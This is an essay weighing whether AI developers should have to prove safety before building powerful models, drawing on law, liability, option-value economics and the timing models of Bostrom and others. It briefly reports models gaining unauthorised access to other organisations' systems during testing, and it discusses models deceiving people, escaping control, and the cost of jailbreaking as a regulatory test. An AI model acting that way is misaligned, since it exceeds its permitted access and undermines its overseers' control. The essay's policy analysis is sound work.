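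The burden of proof also affects how much evidence there will be. A company has little reason to pay for research that might settle the matter if its critics lose whenever the evidence is inconclusive, but a strong reason if the company loses instead. It would still have a reason to hide bad results, so whoever judges the evidence needs access to the raw data as well as the company's summary.

The legal support for shifting the burden of proof is weaker than the reasoning for it. Weeramantry was in the minority, and in 2010 the same court ruled on Argentina's complaint that a pulp mill would pollute the River Uruguay. Argentina wanted Uruguay to prove that it wouldn't. The court accepted that a precautionary approach might be relevant to interpreting the treaty between the two countries, but rejected the idea that it shifts the burden of proof.

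Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to address the risk of human extinction from AI, under the precautionary principle and the human right to life. They accept that scientists disagree about whether the threat exists, but think waiting for proof could leave it too late to act. If they are right, the obligation falls on governments. They could meet it by demanding proof of safety from developers, or possibly in other ways, such as inspecting data centres or limiting what models may do.

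Weeramantry's argument also applies less well to AI because he assumed that somebody had the information. France knew a good deal about the rock under its atolls, but AI companies can't fully explain why their models behave as they do. Druzin and colleagues quote China's representative at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, who called AI technologies "uncertain, unexplainable". Requiring companies to hand over information doesn't help when nobody has it. On some matters a company may know less than outsiders do, since a machine-learning engineer is unlikely to be an expert on elections or the job market.

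The argument is therefore a good reason to make developers run tests and disclose the results, but a weaker reason to rule against them when they know no more about the risks than anyone else.

### Nobody agreed to the risk

Developers also impose risks on people who never accepted them. The passenger in Häggström's taxi could tell the driver to wait for the bridge to come down, but people outside an AI company can't tell its developers to wait, even though a loss of control could kill them too. Miotti cites two polls, and neither result looks like consent. In an American poll, 82% of people did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, and in a British one, 74% wanted the government to prevent AI from reaching superhuman abilities. His own organisation, Control AI, commissioned the British poll, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

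But a government can't require everyone's consent. Drivers put pedestrians at risk without asking them, and a rule that demanded unanimous agreement would forbid nearly everything. Delay also harms people who never agreed to it. If a powerful AI would have found a cure for a disease, patients it would have saved will die while regulators study the model.

Supporters of the standard can answer that causing harm is worse than failing to help. You can sue a factory whose pollution gave you cancer, but not a scientist who retired a year before finding the cure. Opponents fairly reply that a ban is more like holding a gun to a surgeon's head to stop an operation, because a regulator would be stopping people who want to do the work. But a surgeon normally operates on one patient, who has agreed to it, while a developer of superintelligence would be taking a risk with everyone, including people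 who would rather wait for the cure.

Consent matters less when the risk falls mainly on willing users. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a tax return risks their own money, and a clear warning may be enough. When the risk is extinction, nobody can opt out. The people at risk then have a good claim to help choose who judges the evidence, though this doesn't settle how strong the evidence must be.

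The public may not be the best judge of whether AI's risks are manageable. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 20 countries and territories about genetically modified food in 2019 and 2020, people who thought it unsafe outnumbered those who thought it safe almost everywhere. In Russia 70% thought it unsafe, and in Spain 47% thought it unsafe and 13% thought it safe. Decades of research had found no special danger. If its developers had needed to persuade a majority of the public, they might have failed however good their evidence was. An expert regulator that answers to an elected government is a reasonable compromise, and most countries handle medicines this way.

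### Nobody could pay for a catastrophe

Governments often let companies take risks and make them pay for any harm afterwards. This can make companies careful without anyone having to prove safety in advance. The trial lawyer Sean Domnick argued to US senators, in *Sean Domnick Statement*, that companies build safer products from the start when they know people can sue them, even if nobody has yet.

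Liability works only if victims have a realistic chance of winning. *Let's think about lowering the burden of proof for liability* points out that under many laws a victim has to show that someone did something wrong and that this caused the harm. That is hard when the system acts partly on its own and its makers can't explain why it did what it did. If a trading program loses your savings, you may never find out whether a programmer made a mistake.

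Strict liability would remove part of this difficulty, because the company would have to pay for the harm even if it had been careful. According to *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should reconsider its embrace of strict liability*, the Future of Life Institute, which was behind the letter, asked the European Commission for such a regime covering high-risk and general-purpose AI. The institute therefore wanted companies to pay for harm as well as prove safety in advance. But strict liability has side effects. In *Mackenzie Arnold Statement*, Arnold noted that if a law punished companies when thieves stole their models, a company could avoid the penalty by publishing its model for free, because the model could then no longer be stolen. He suggested exemptions for companies that qualify for a safe harbour, or a rule covering only the largest developers.

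None of this helps much with a catastrophe. Nobody would be left to sue if AI killed everyone, and if a developer's model helped someone release a virus like the one that caused Covid-19, the developer could pay only a fraction of the damage. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that Covid-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion, which is more than any company in the world is worth. A company can lose only what it owns, so it has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs ten times its value or a thousand times.

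The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed charging companies for disasters that nearly happened, so that they pay for catastrophic risk while they still have the money. Suppose a model causes $1 million of damage in an accident, and experts believe that one in 10,000 such accidents would have become a $1 trillion disaster. A court could add $100 million to the damages, which is one ten-thousandth of $1 trillion.

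This use of liability is clever, but it requires small accidents to happen before the large one, and a court to estimate the chance that a small accident would have grown into a catastrophe. Developers have been unable to calculate that same probability for a safety argument. If the first serious failure is a catastrophe that no one recovers from, no case will reach a court. Liability works well for harms that a company could survive and pay for, but for larger harms someone has to check the system beforehand.

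### The "Taking control" proposal

Miotti turned the demand for proof into a scheme with two limits on the computation a developer may use to train a model. Below the lower limit, which he calls the danger threshold, developers could continue as before. Above it, they would need a regulator's permission and affirmative evidence that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. Government inspectors would check the evidence.

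No company could build a model above the upper limit, whatever evidence it had. Only a new international body, the Multinational AGI Consortium or MAGIC, could do so, in a secure facility. Miotti suggested starting the upper limit at 10^24 operations, which he describes as around the size of ChatGPT. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25, or 20 times the limit. His scheme would therefore have made it illegal for a company to train GPT-4, whereas the letter would have allowed companies to keep building models that powerful. He doesn't give a figure for the lower limit, so it is unclear how many companies would have had the chance to prove anything.

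Between the two limits, the developer gathers the evidence and a regulator judges it, and inconclusive evidence counts against the developer. Miotti contrasts this with companies' own safety policies, under which a developer can continue until tests find a dangerous ability. Testers can look only for the dangers on a list, and nobody has a complete list. If they find nothing, the company goes ahead under its own policy, whereas a regulator under Miotti's scheme could still refuse.

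For example, he says a developer might have to show that it understands how its model reaches conclusions, that the model can't deceive people on its own initiative, or that "jailbreaking" the model (tricking it into ignoring its safeguards) would cost more than $100,000. A regulator could measure that cost by paying people to attempt a jailbreak. But a model could be very expensive to jailbreak and still escape its developer's control, so passing this test would be little evidence that it couldn't cause extinction. The examples about understanding and deception are much more relevant to that danger, but they are also much harder to test.

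The scheme is less clear about who would judge MAGIC. Its researchers would study how to control powerful AI, and they and "world leaders" could go ahead once they had compelling evidence that it was safe. The people who wanted to build the system would therefore help judge their own evidence, which is one of Miotti's complaints about AI companies. MAGIC would have no shareholders and, if the ban held, no rivals, so there would be less pressure to cut corners. But its scientists would still have a career interest in success, and its member governments might want the military and economic benefits. Druzin and colleagues describe both countries and companies as trapped in an AI arms race that none can safely leave on its own. A government in that position may be too willing to accept the evidence.

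### The case from history

Opponents of the letter's standard argue that the burden of proof should fall on those who want to treat AI as an exception, not on its developers. Inventors have rarely had to prove that a new technology was safe before they built it. Governments let companies sell DDT, asbestos and leaded petrol, and restricted these products only after people had seen the harm. Even for medicines, the United States has required proof of safety only since 1938. Opponents also argue that if governments had demanded proof for every earlier technology, they might have blocked many useful ones.

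History supports the claim about what governments did, but the examples make the policy look poor. In 1924 five workers died after making the lead additive for petrol at a refinery in New Jersey. The US Surgeon General called a conference, and a committee of experts found no good grounds for banning leaded petrol, though it wanted more research. Robert Kehoe, a scientist paid by the industry, did most of that research over the next four decades. He held that companies could keep selling the additive until someone proved it was harming the public. The United States began to phase it out only in the 1970s and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, by which time lead had damaged the brains of millions of children.

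Opponents can fairly reply that examples like leaded petrol are a biased sample, because people remember inventions that went wrong and rarely mention that the inventors of the bicycle and the radio didn't need a safety licence. A rule that would have stopped leaded petrol might also have delayed the radio.

Supporters also point out that Western governments now require safety checks on houses, bridges, electrical goods and toys. Opponents answer that most of these rules rest on decades of experience with similar products, and that governments wrote them after people had got hurt. This is true, but engineers now list in advance the ways a bridge could fail. A court may also find a company negligent if it ignores a danger it knew about, and AI companies have been warned about the risks.

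The next question is whether AI is different enough from other technologies to be an exception. Some supporters find it strange that anyone would ask for proof of this, since AI might invent other technologies, act without supervision and copy itself. Listing such differences can meet the burden of proof, but in 2023 opponents thought the ones listed for AI were still too theoretical. They expected that governments would eventually have to regulate AI quite heavily, but wanted to wait until the harms were clearer.

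Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, makes a more radical objection. He questions whether AI is unique in threatening human survival, because he thinks the boundary around "human species" is arbitrary. He compares people who fear replacement by AI to a tribe of hunter-gatherers who might have seen the arrival of farming as the end of everything that mattered to them. If he is right, the disaster might not be so bad, but that doesn't show that AI is safe. A regulator who answers to living people could not accept his argument as evidence that a developer had met the standard.

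### Danger in principle and safety in practice

Each side could bear part of the burden of proof. Critics would first have to show that a type of technology could be dangerous in principle. Anyone who wanted to build a particular system of that type would then have to show that it was safe in practice. With nuclear power, for example, someone who knows nothing about it has no reason to fear a "power plant", so critics have to explain chain reactions and radiation. Once they have, anyone who wants to build a reactor should have to show that it is safe, even if no reactor has ever exploded.

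This resembles Weeramantry's approach, in which New Zealand had to make an initial case before France had to answer. It also deals with the worry about bicycles and radios, because no one could have made a serious case that a bicycle might kill millions of people.

Supporters think critics of AI met their part of the burden of proof years ago, and some cite surveys of experts. Druzin and colleagues describe one in which over a third of AI researchers in 2022 thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Such surveys show that the fear is not a fringe view, but they only measure what researchers believe, and researchers have no past AI catastrophes to base their beliefs on.

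By 2026 there was more direct evidence. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during testing. Google had revealed that its Gemini model hacked three companies. In 2023 supporters could ask opponents whether they would agree to regulate before training if a single model escaped control and people then shut it down. These incidents come close to such a case, and they give opponents who wanted concrete harms instead of theory some examples. They don't show that AI could cause extinction, and LawAI accepts that models are not yet willing or able to do something like disable the power grid of the north-eastern United States.

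Even if critics have shown that AI is dangerous in principle, opponents of a general pause prefer rules for specific systems and specific dangers. When a regulator licenses models one at a time, each developer has to prove only that its own model is safe. They argue that a general pause would require the whole industry to prove that AI can be safe in the abstract, which no single company can do, and would stop harmless products along with dangerous ones.

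Supporters of a pause give two answers, which don't fit together very well. Some think the difference is mostly a matter of words, because a pause with an exception for any developer that proves its model safe works the same way as a law that makes models illegal until a regulator approves them. Others think it is right to ask for proof about the whole class, because all the largest models are neural networks that nobody understands. They compare this to nuclear weapons, where governments don't negotiate a separate treaty for each design of bomb.

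The objection to a general pause is a good argument against the letter's six-month stop, which made no exception for a developer with good evidence, but it is much weaker against the letter's standard. The standard ties the required confidence to "a system's potential effects", so a developer could meet it with evidence about a single system. If no developer can produce such evidence because nobody understands neural networks, the standard would have the same effect as a general ban, except that a developer that made a breakthrough could still build.

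Some opponents doubted that OpenAI should have to prove that even GPT-5 was safe before releasing it. OpenAI released it in August 2025 and no catastrophe followed. This is only weak evidence for the opponents' view, because a release with a chance of catastrophe as high as 1% would still go well 99 times out of 100.

### Cowen and Alexander

Two American bloggers had a similar argument in March 2023, the week the letter became public. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, wrote that nobody can predict the long-run effects of a radical new technology. People in the fifteenth century could not have foreseen what the printing press would do, and he thought stopping it would have been a mistake. He considered extinction one distant possibility among many, and he wanted those who fear AI to produce a worked-out model of how it would happen rather than long chains of verbal argument.

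A model of how AI could cause extinction would be useful. Climate scientists can calculate how much a given amount of carbon dioxide should warm the planet and check their calculations against past temperatures, so a critic can see which assumption to attack. The case for extinction from AI has no model as good. But Cowen's demand for one puts the whole burden of proof on one side, since nobody has a worked-out model in which superintelligence turns out well either.

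The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied that Cowen had committed the "safe uncertainty fallacy", which is to argue that because we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine. He imagined astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would know what the aliens wanted, but few people would find this reassuring. Alexander added that if Cowen really had no information, he should put the chance of disaster at 50%, just as he would the chance that a sentence made of nonsense words is true, and that he would need an argument to defend a much lower figure.

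Alexander is right that uncertainty is not evidence of safety, but it is not evidence of danger either. His 50% depends on how someone words the question. If there are two possibilities, that AI kills everyone or that it doesn't, ignorance seems to give each of them 50%. If there are ten, and AI kills everyone in only one, the same ignorance gives 10%, even though nobody has learned anything more about AI. Cowen's talk of many distant possibilities relies on dividing the future into many outcomes, while Alexander's answer relies on dividing it into only a few.

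Neither writer can win the argument by pointing to what people don't know. A regulator who has heard both still has to decide whether the developer may build.

### When the evidence is evenly balanced

Suppose a regulator has studied all the evidence on a proposed model and thinks it equally likely to be safe or dangerous. The outcome then depends on who has the burden of proof. The developer can build the model if critics have to prove it dangerous, but not if the developer has to prove it safe.

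That might sound like a rare situation, but the burden decides many more cases when the standard of proof is high. Let p be the probability that the model is safe, in the regulator's view, and let s be the level of certainty that the law requires. The two rules are:

burden on the developer: build only if p ≥ s

burden on the critics: build unless 1 − p ≥ s

Suppose the law requires 95% certainty. If the developer has the burden of proof, it can build a model only when the model is at least 95% likely to be safe. If critics have the burden, the developer can build unless the model is at least 95% likely to be dangerous. So when the chance that the model is safe is above 5% but below 95%, whether the developer can build depends on who has the burden. For a technology as uncertain as AI, that could cover almost every serious case.

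The rule that critics must prove danger fails even with a lower standard of proof. Earlier in March 2023, Alexander had put the chance that AI would kill everyone at about 33%. If critics only had to show that disaster was more likely than not, a regulator who shared his estimate would still have to let the developer go ahead. Critics could reasonably ask to be required to prove only a smaller risk, such as a 1% chance of catastrophe. But a regulator can be just as unsure whether the chance is above 1%, and the developer can then build because the critics haven't proved their case.

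Putting the burden of proof on developers produces the opposite mistake, because it can block products that pose little risk. A company might want to build a tutoring program that is no more powerful than those already in schools, and whose worst likely outcome is that some children learn less algebra. Nobody can prove the program will do more good than harm, because the studies are small and conflict. Under a strict reading of the letter's standard, the company couldn't build it.

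Sharing the burden gives better results in both examples. If the evidence is evenly balanced on whether tutoring programs could cause a catastrophe, the critics lose and the company can build. If critics have shown that superintelligence could cause one, but the evidence is evenly balanced on whether a particular design is safe, the developer loses and can't build. Miotti's lower limit on computation is a shortcut to the same result, since a developer that exceeds it has to prove its model is safe without anyone first having to make a case against it.

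A regulator could also compare the expected benefits of building with the expected harms, instead of assigning a burden of proof. Some people on both sides would prefer this because they think arguments about who should bear the burden can't be settled. The comparison works if the regulator can estimate the probabilities. If it can't, the result depends on the probabilities it assumes at the start, so choosing them in effect decides which side loses.

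All of this assumes a judge who will admit that the evidence is evenly balanced. A company that judges its own model while racing a rival has a strong incentive to see the evidence as slightly favoring safety. Even if the company formally bore the burden of proof, at a high standard, it would still conclude that it had met that standard.

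## Does the risk of irreversible harm justify proof before building?

Engineers have made most dangerous technologies safer by studying accidents. After a plane crash, investigators recover the wreckage, work out what failed and tell airlines how to fix it. People may not get that chance with powerful AI. Nobody could correct the mistake if a developer permanently lost control of a superintelligence, or learn from it if the system killed everyone. Supporters of the letter's standard conclude that developers need evidence that the risks are manageable before they build such a system.

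The argument is strong where the loss would be permanent, but many AI failures wouldn't cause permanent loss. Anthropic was able to investigate the break-ins by its Claude models that it disclosed in 2026, and failures like these may teach developers something about more powerful systems. The argument also assumes that people will learn something useful while they wait, because otherwise waiting only postpones the same risk.

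### The value of keeping a choice open

Option value is what you gain by keeping a choice open until you know more. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A government that leaves a valley wild this year can still build a dam there next year, but it can't get the valley back after flooding it. If the government expects to learn more about what the valley is worth, leaving it wild has an extra value that comparing average costs and benefits misses, even if the government doesn't mind taking risks. In *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974), Claude Henry similarly showed that people who replace an uncertain future with its average make irreversible choices too readily.

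Suppose that building a powerful AI now brings a gain of 10 straight away. After that, there is a 90% chance of a further gain of 100 and a 10% chance of an irreversible loss of 500. The expected value of building now is:

10 + 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 50

Waiting gives up the immediate 10. Say there is a probability q that researchers discover during the wait whether the system is safe. If they do, society builds it only if it is safe, which is worth 0.9 × 100, or 90. If they discover nothing, society faces the original gamble without the first 10, which is worth 40. So the value of waiting is:

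90q + 40(1 − q) = 40 + 50q

Building now is worth 50, so waiting is better only when q, the chance that researchers find the answer, is above 0.2. If that chance is one in two, waiting is worth 65 and society should wait. If it is one in ten, waiting is worth 45 and society should build now, even though the possible loss is just as large and permanent. The case for delay therefore depends on how likely researchers are to find the answer during the delay.

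Irreversibility still matters a great deal. Suppose people could shut down a dangerous system after it had done damage of only 20. Building now would be worth 10 + 90 − 2, or 98, while waiting would be worth at most 90, even if researchers were certain to find the answer. When people can correct a mistake with little loss, they usually do better to try something and see what happens.

The example also assumes that nobody else builds the system in the meantime. If a rival builds it with probability r, and everyone then faces the same gamble, the value of waiting falls to 40 + 50q(1 − r). When r is 0.5, waiting is better only if researchers have a more than 40% chance of finding the answer. When r is 0.8 or higher, waiting can't beat building now, however good the research is. This is one reason for a pause to include every key actor, as the letter proposed.

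None of this yet gives a reason to demand proof. A regulator who waited and learned nothing would still do better to allow the system, which is worth 40 on average, than to ban it, which is worth nothing. The case for proof comes from the size of the loss. If p is the probability of disaster and L is the loss, a regulator who has finished waiting should allow the system only if:

p < 100 / (100 + L)

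The highest acceptable risk is 17% for a loss of 500, about 2% for a loss of 5,000, and one in a million for a loss of 100 million. The rule resembles the expected-harm formula T/H, except that it allows more risk when the benefits are larger. Irreversibility is a reason to look for evidence first, but we need to be almost certain only when the possible loss is very large.

### Paying for an option

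In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) bases a version of the precautionary principle on option value. Under his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who face an irreversible harm, and don't know how large or likely it is, should buy an "option" to prevent it later. For example, a government might pay to keep a forest standing for ten years while biologists study its species. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes this as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information comes in.

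The premium for waiting can be too high to justify the delay. In the worked example, the premium is 10 and the information is worth 50q, so a regulator can compare the two. The letter's standard sets no limit on that premium, so a developer has to wait even if people are very unlikely to learn anything from the delay.

Sunstein (2010) also points out in *Irreversibility* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time moves in only one direction. If a regulator holds back a tutoring program for a year, the pupils who would have used it never get that school year back, and neither do pupils whom the program teaches badly. If this kind of irreversibility were enough to require proof of safety, almost every choice would need such proof, including the choice to do nothing.

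He considers two narrower meanings of "irreversible". In economics, a loss is irreversible when it takes away flexibility that people may want later. In ethics, a loss can be irreversible because the thing lost was unique and money can't replace it. If a species of fish dies out, for example, a government can compensate a fishing village for its lost income but can't buy back the fish. Human extinction is irreversible in both senses. The harm from a chatbot's bad tax advice is irreversible in neither, because the customer can correct the return and the company can correct the chatbot.

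Sunstein's 2006 article proposes a separate principle for catastrophes, under which governments should take special precautions against the worst case. He argues that people tend to underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe, and that regulators sometimes can't assign a probability to the worst case. Both reasons apply to losing control of a superintelligence, so his work supports the letter's standard for the most extreme risks. But he also thinks precaution has drawbacks, and in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002) he had already argued that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option.

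### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Economists who include option value in their models of AI reach different conclusions about delay, mainly because they assume different things about how people learn.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) modeled an economy with many sectors, such as banking and education. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that is more productive and improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be open to serious misuse, and if it does, some sectors that have adopted it can't easily go back, so the damage continues. Society doesn't know at first how dangerous the technology is, but it learns more over time.

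The best policy in this model is to adopt the technology slowly at first, then faster as people become more confident that it is safe. Companies left to themselves adopt it too quickly, because they get the extra productivity while other people suffer much of the damage. A regulation that treats every sector alike helps but usually isn't enough, because misuse could do far more damage in some sectors, such as banking, than in others.

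Acemoglu and Lensman also found that faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. This happens when the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity. A system that does twice as much useful work can also do twice as much harm in the wrong hands, and the extra harm can outweigh the extra benefit. The letter demands more confidence as a system's potential "effects" grow, including the good ones, which makes sense if the same power produces both good and bad effects.

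In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025), the economist Joshua Gans instead assumed that regulators find out about some harms only when people use AI in the real world, so a delay postpones the evidence as well as the harm. He found that this generally favours faster adoption, because people discover the harms sooner and can react to them. In the worked example, q would be zero for anyone who waited, and building now would be better than waiting, by 50 to 40.

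Gans's argument is strong for many of the harms the letter describes. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use. For example, ten years of laboratory research might not show whether pupils would use chatbots to learn algebra or to avoid learning it, but schools found out within months of getting them.

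A small trial can be better than either waiting or building in full. Suppose society builds a tenth of the system first, gains 1 straight away, and finds out for certain whether the full system would be safe. If a dangerous system at this scale does only 50 of damage, the trial is worth:

1 + 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 86

A small trial is better than building in full, and it is better than waiting unless researchers are at least 92% likely to find the answer without a trial. Drug trials start small for the same reason.

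Trying a small version first fails if that version can do as much damage as the full one. A trial that risks the full loss of 500 is worth only 41, less than building now. A superintelligence may carry this risk, since one escaped copy could do as much harm as a million copies on sale, and it would then be too late to use anything learned from the escape. Gans's argument is therefore strong for AI in classrooms and offices but weak for AI that could permanently escape human control.

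In a commentary adapted from a lecture, Gans (2024) recommended finding ways to make AI adoption more reversible, including changes to institutions and infrastructure. For example, a hospital might keep enough staff trained to read X-rays without AI that it could still treat patients after turning off a faulty system. Such measures cost money, but they reduce the need for proof in advance because people could undo more mistakes.

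Both models are about how widely people use a technology, so they bear less directly on the letter's demand for confidence before training.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

The economist Charles Jones set aside learning and asked how much risk of extinction people should accept for economic growth. In the simple model from *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of use carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society decides how many years to use AI, then stops and keeps the higher standard of living.

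The answer depends on how much people value life compared with consumption. Jones assumes that for Americans today, a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. In this model, one more year of AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of death, which is as bad as losing 6% of consumption, so society should use AI. If the risk were 2% a year, it would be as bad as losing 12%, and society should never start.

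As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Jones calculates that if each doubling of consumption makes people better off by the same amount, society should use AI for 40 years. By then people would be about 55 times richer, and the chance that AI had killed everyone would be about one in three. If each doubling is worth only half as much as the one before, society should stop after four and a half years, when people would be 57% richer and the total risk would be a little over 4%.

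Few people could say which of these assumptions fits their own preferences, yet the tolerable risk differs between them by a factor of about eight. Both figures are far from the one in 100,000 that supporters of affirmative safety have suggested for a loss of control. The tolerable risk rises if AI also prevents ordinary deaths, because people who are already rich have little reason to risk their lives for more wealth but much more reason to do so for extra years of life.

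Jones's simple model helps show what people would have to believe to accept a large risk. It is little help in judging the value of proof, because the risk is known and never changes, so society has nothing to learn. It also assumes that people can stop using AI whenever they like, which they couldn't do if they had lost control of it. In 2024, Tom Houlden extended the model so that a pause could make AI safer. His code contained an error, and his corrected calculations in 2025 showed that a pause was the best choice under some assumptions.

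### People who would die waiting

Delaying powerful AI can also do irreversible harm, because people it might have saved will die in the meantime. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* persuaded many people to worry about AI, makes this argument in a 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might be able to cure the diseases that kill most of them and reverse ageing. The paper compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who will certainly die without an operation but may die during it.

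He first compares building superintelligence now with never building it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If ageing stopped and everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

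The argument can hold even if superintelligence probably wouldn't cure ageing. If a safe superintelligence has only a 10% chance of giving people 1,400 years, and otherwise gives them nothing extra, they can still expect 176 years on average, and the limit on acceptable risk is 77%. Someone who cares only about how long people now alive will live would need a very low opinion of the technology to reject it completely.

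The comparison leaves out the letter's option of building later, when there is evidence of safety. Bostrom therefore added a second model in which safety research reduces the risk each year. If the risk falls by a tenth of its current value each year, the best wait is about eight months for a starting risk of 20% and 9.4 years for a starting risk of 50%. If research makes no progress, launching at once is best unless the risk is above 97%, for the same reason that waiting is worse in the worked example when q is zero.

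The eight-month wait in Bostrom's model is hard to reconcile with any ordinary idea of proof. The risk falls only from 20% to about 19% during the wait, so launching at the end of it means accepting almost a one-in-five chance that everyone dies.

It also depends on a shortcut that overstates the harm of waiting. Bostrom's 170,000 deaths a day come to 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the world's population. But his timing model gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which would mean about 200 million deaths. That rate produces the right average life expectancy but puts too many deaths in the next few years, even though most people alive today are young enough to live for decades. With the actual death rate in the same model, the best wait grows from eight months to about 11 years, or slightly less because today's population is aging, and the risk at launch falls to about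 6%. Bostrom's basic point survives, since people still die during a delay and the delay must still make AI safer to be worthwhile, but his case for very short waits looks much weaker.

Bostrom also found that if people care less about years in the distant future, represented by a discount rate of 3% a year, the eight-month wait becomes 2.6 years. If quality of life would be better after superintelligence, that favours an earlier launch. He also argues that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want it sooner, since they have less time to wait or less to lose. Häggström, who is 58, strongly disagrees. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" and worries that the race to superintelligence will kill him before he reaches 65.

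Investing in anti-ageing medicine or cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) could also make delay less deadly, as some readers of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* suggested. Replying on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom agreed that progress in either would be a reason to wait longer, but added that progress on ageing had been slow and few people had signed up for cryonics. Still, a government that wants to delay superintelligence has a good reason to spend more on medical research.

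### Future generations

Bostrom's calculations count only people who already exist, though he says he doesn't endorse this as a complete view of what matters. The restriction has a large effect because it gives no weight to all the future generations who would never live if superintelligence killed everyone.

Deaths during a delay are permanent, as extinction is, but society can recover from them. If the world waits ten years, hundreds of millions of people will die whom an earlier launch might have saved. That loss is terrible for the people who die, but the survivors can still build superintelligence, cure ageing and have children. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to do any of these things.

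One reader of Bostrom's paper suggested a thought experiment in which everyone in the world becomes infertile but lives happily until they die. Nobody alive loses any years of life, so a calculation of life expectancy shows no harm, yet practically any politician would call it a catastrophe. Existing people care about what happens after they die, and a fair account of their interests has to include that.

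It is harder to establish how much people care about future generations. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on current citizens than on distant generations. Another reader pointed to falling birth rates and to research by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked about extinction in the simplest way did not judge it uniquely bad. This is decent evidence that people don't value all future lives equally with their own, but it doesn't show that they value them at zero, which Bostrom's calculations require.

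Even a modest concern for the future lengthens the best wait. A reader rebuilt the timing model and assumed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for all future generations. With a 20% initial risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait rose from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 more years to about 1,008, and the risk at launch fell to about 6%. Correcting the model's death rate would allow an even longer wait for the same sacrifice.

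For someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival, a different reason not to wait forever is that something else might destroy humanity first. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, notes that superintelligence could reduce other dangers, such as engineered diseases. Delay therefore tends to make humanity safer when AI is a large part of the total risk, and less safe when other threats are larger.

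In the model in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), humanity should delay AGI as long as each year of safety research improves its chances of survival by more than a year of other dangers reduces them. Suppose the AI risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, while other threats have a one-in-1,000 chance of destroying humanity each year. The best wait is about 29 years, which leaves an AI risk of just under 1% at launch. If other threats have a one-in-100 chance each year, the best wait falls to about eight years, and the AI risk at launch is almost 9%.

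Counting future generations therefore supports a much longer delay, but it doesn't by itself support requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. People who want a much smaller risk have to believe that the background danger is very low, or that safety research will progress much faster than in these examples. Binder also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger risks. This is a reason not to leave the decision to a few developers, who might rationally accept a risk for themselves that would be reckless for humanity.

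Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) strongly favored delay. It estimated that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The future could last for billions of years, so even 10 million years is a small part of it. Bostrom's 2003 and 2026 recommendations are very different, but they are consistent because they rest on different assumptions about whose interests count.

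### Waiting for a test or a date

Bostrom also modeled what happens when people can test a superintelligence before launching it. They don't know how dangerous the system is. Safety researchers work on it and test it from time to time, and a dangerous system is more likely to fail a test. The tests are usually too crude to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, but they can identify the worst systems.

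The best plan is then to launch sooner if the system keeps passing tests and later if it keeps failing them, which a fixed pause doesn't allow. In one scenario, where AGI arrives after five years and research makes steady progress, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 years to about three and reduces the risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, testing shortens the average pause by about two years and slightly increases the risk. Testing improves the expected result in all eight scenarios, though by less than 4% each time.

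This is a good argument for the letter's standard over its six-month pause. Bostrom thinks a rule that allowed AGI only once it had met safety standards might be better in theory than a ban, but he warns that precise enough criteria could be hard to write. He adds that a badly designed pause could push work to less careful countries or secret military projects, or turn into a permanent ban, which would also be an irreversible loss.

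Bostrom, however, expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so he recommends moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing before full deployment. This conflicts with the letter, which calls for confidence that the risks are manageable before anyone builds the system. His plan works only if researchers can keep a superintelligence under control while they find out whether it is safe.

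## Could any developer meet the standard?

If researchers learn most about an AI system's dangers by studying the finished system, as Bostrom expects, a developer may be unable to produce good evidence before building it. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then spending a year at OpenAI working on AI safety, responded within days of the letter's release. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, he asked the signatories how they would ever know it was safe to resume, and why the precautionary principle wouldn't apply forever. Supporters of the standard who can't answer him are in effect asking for a permanent ban, and would have to defend it as one.

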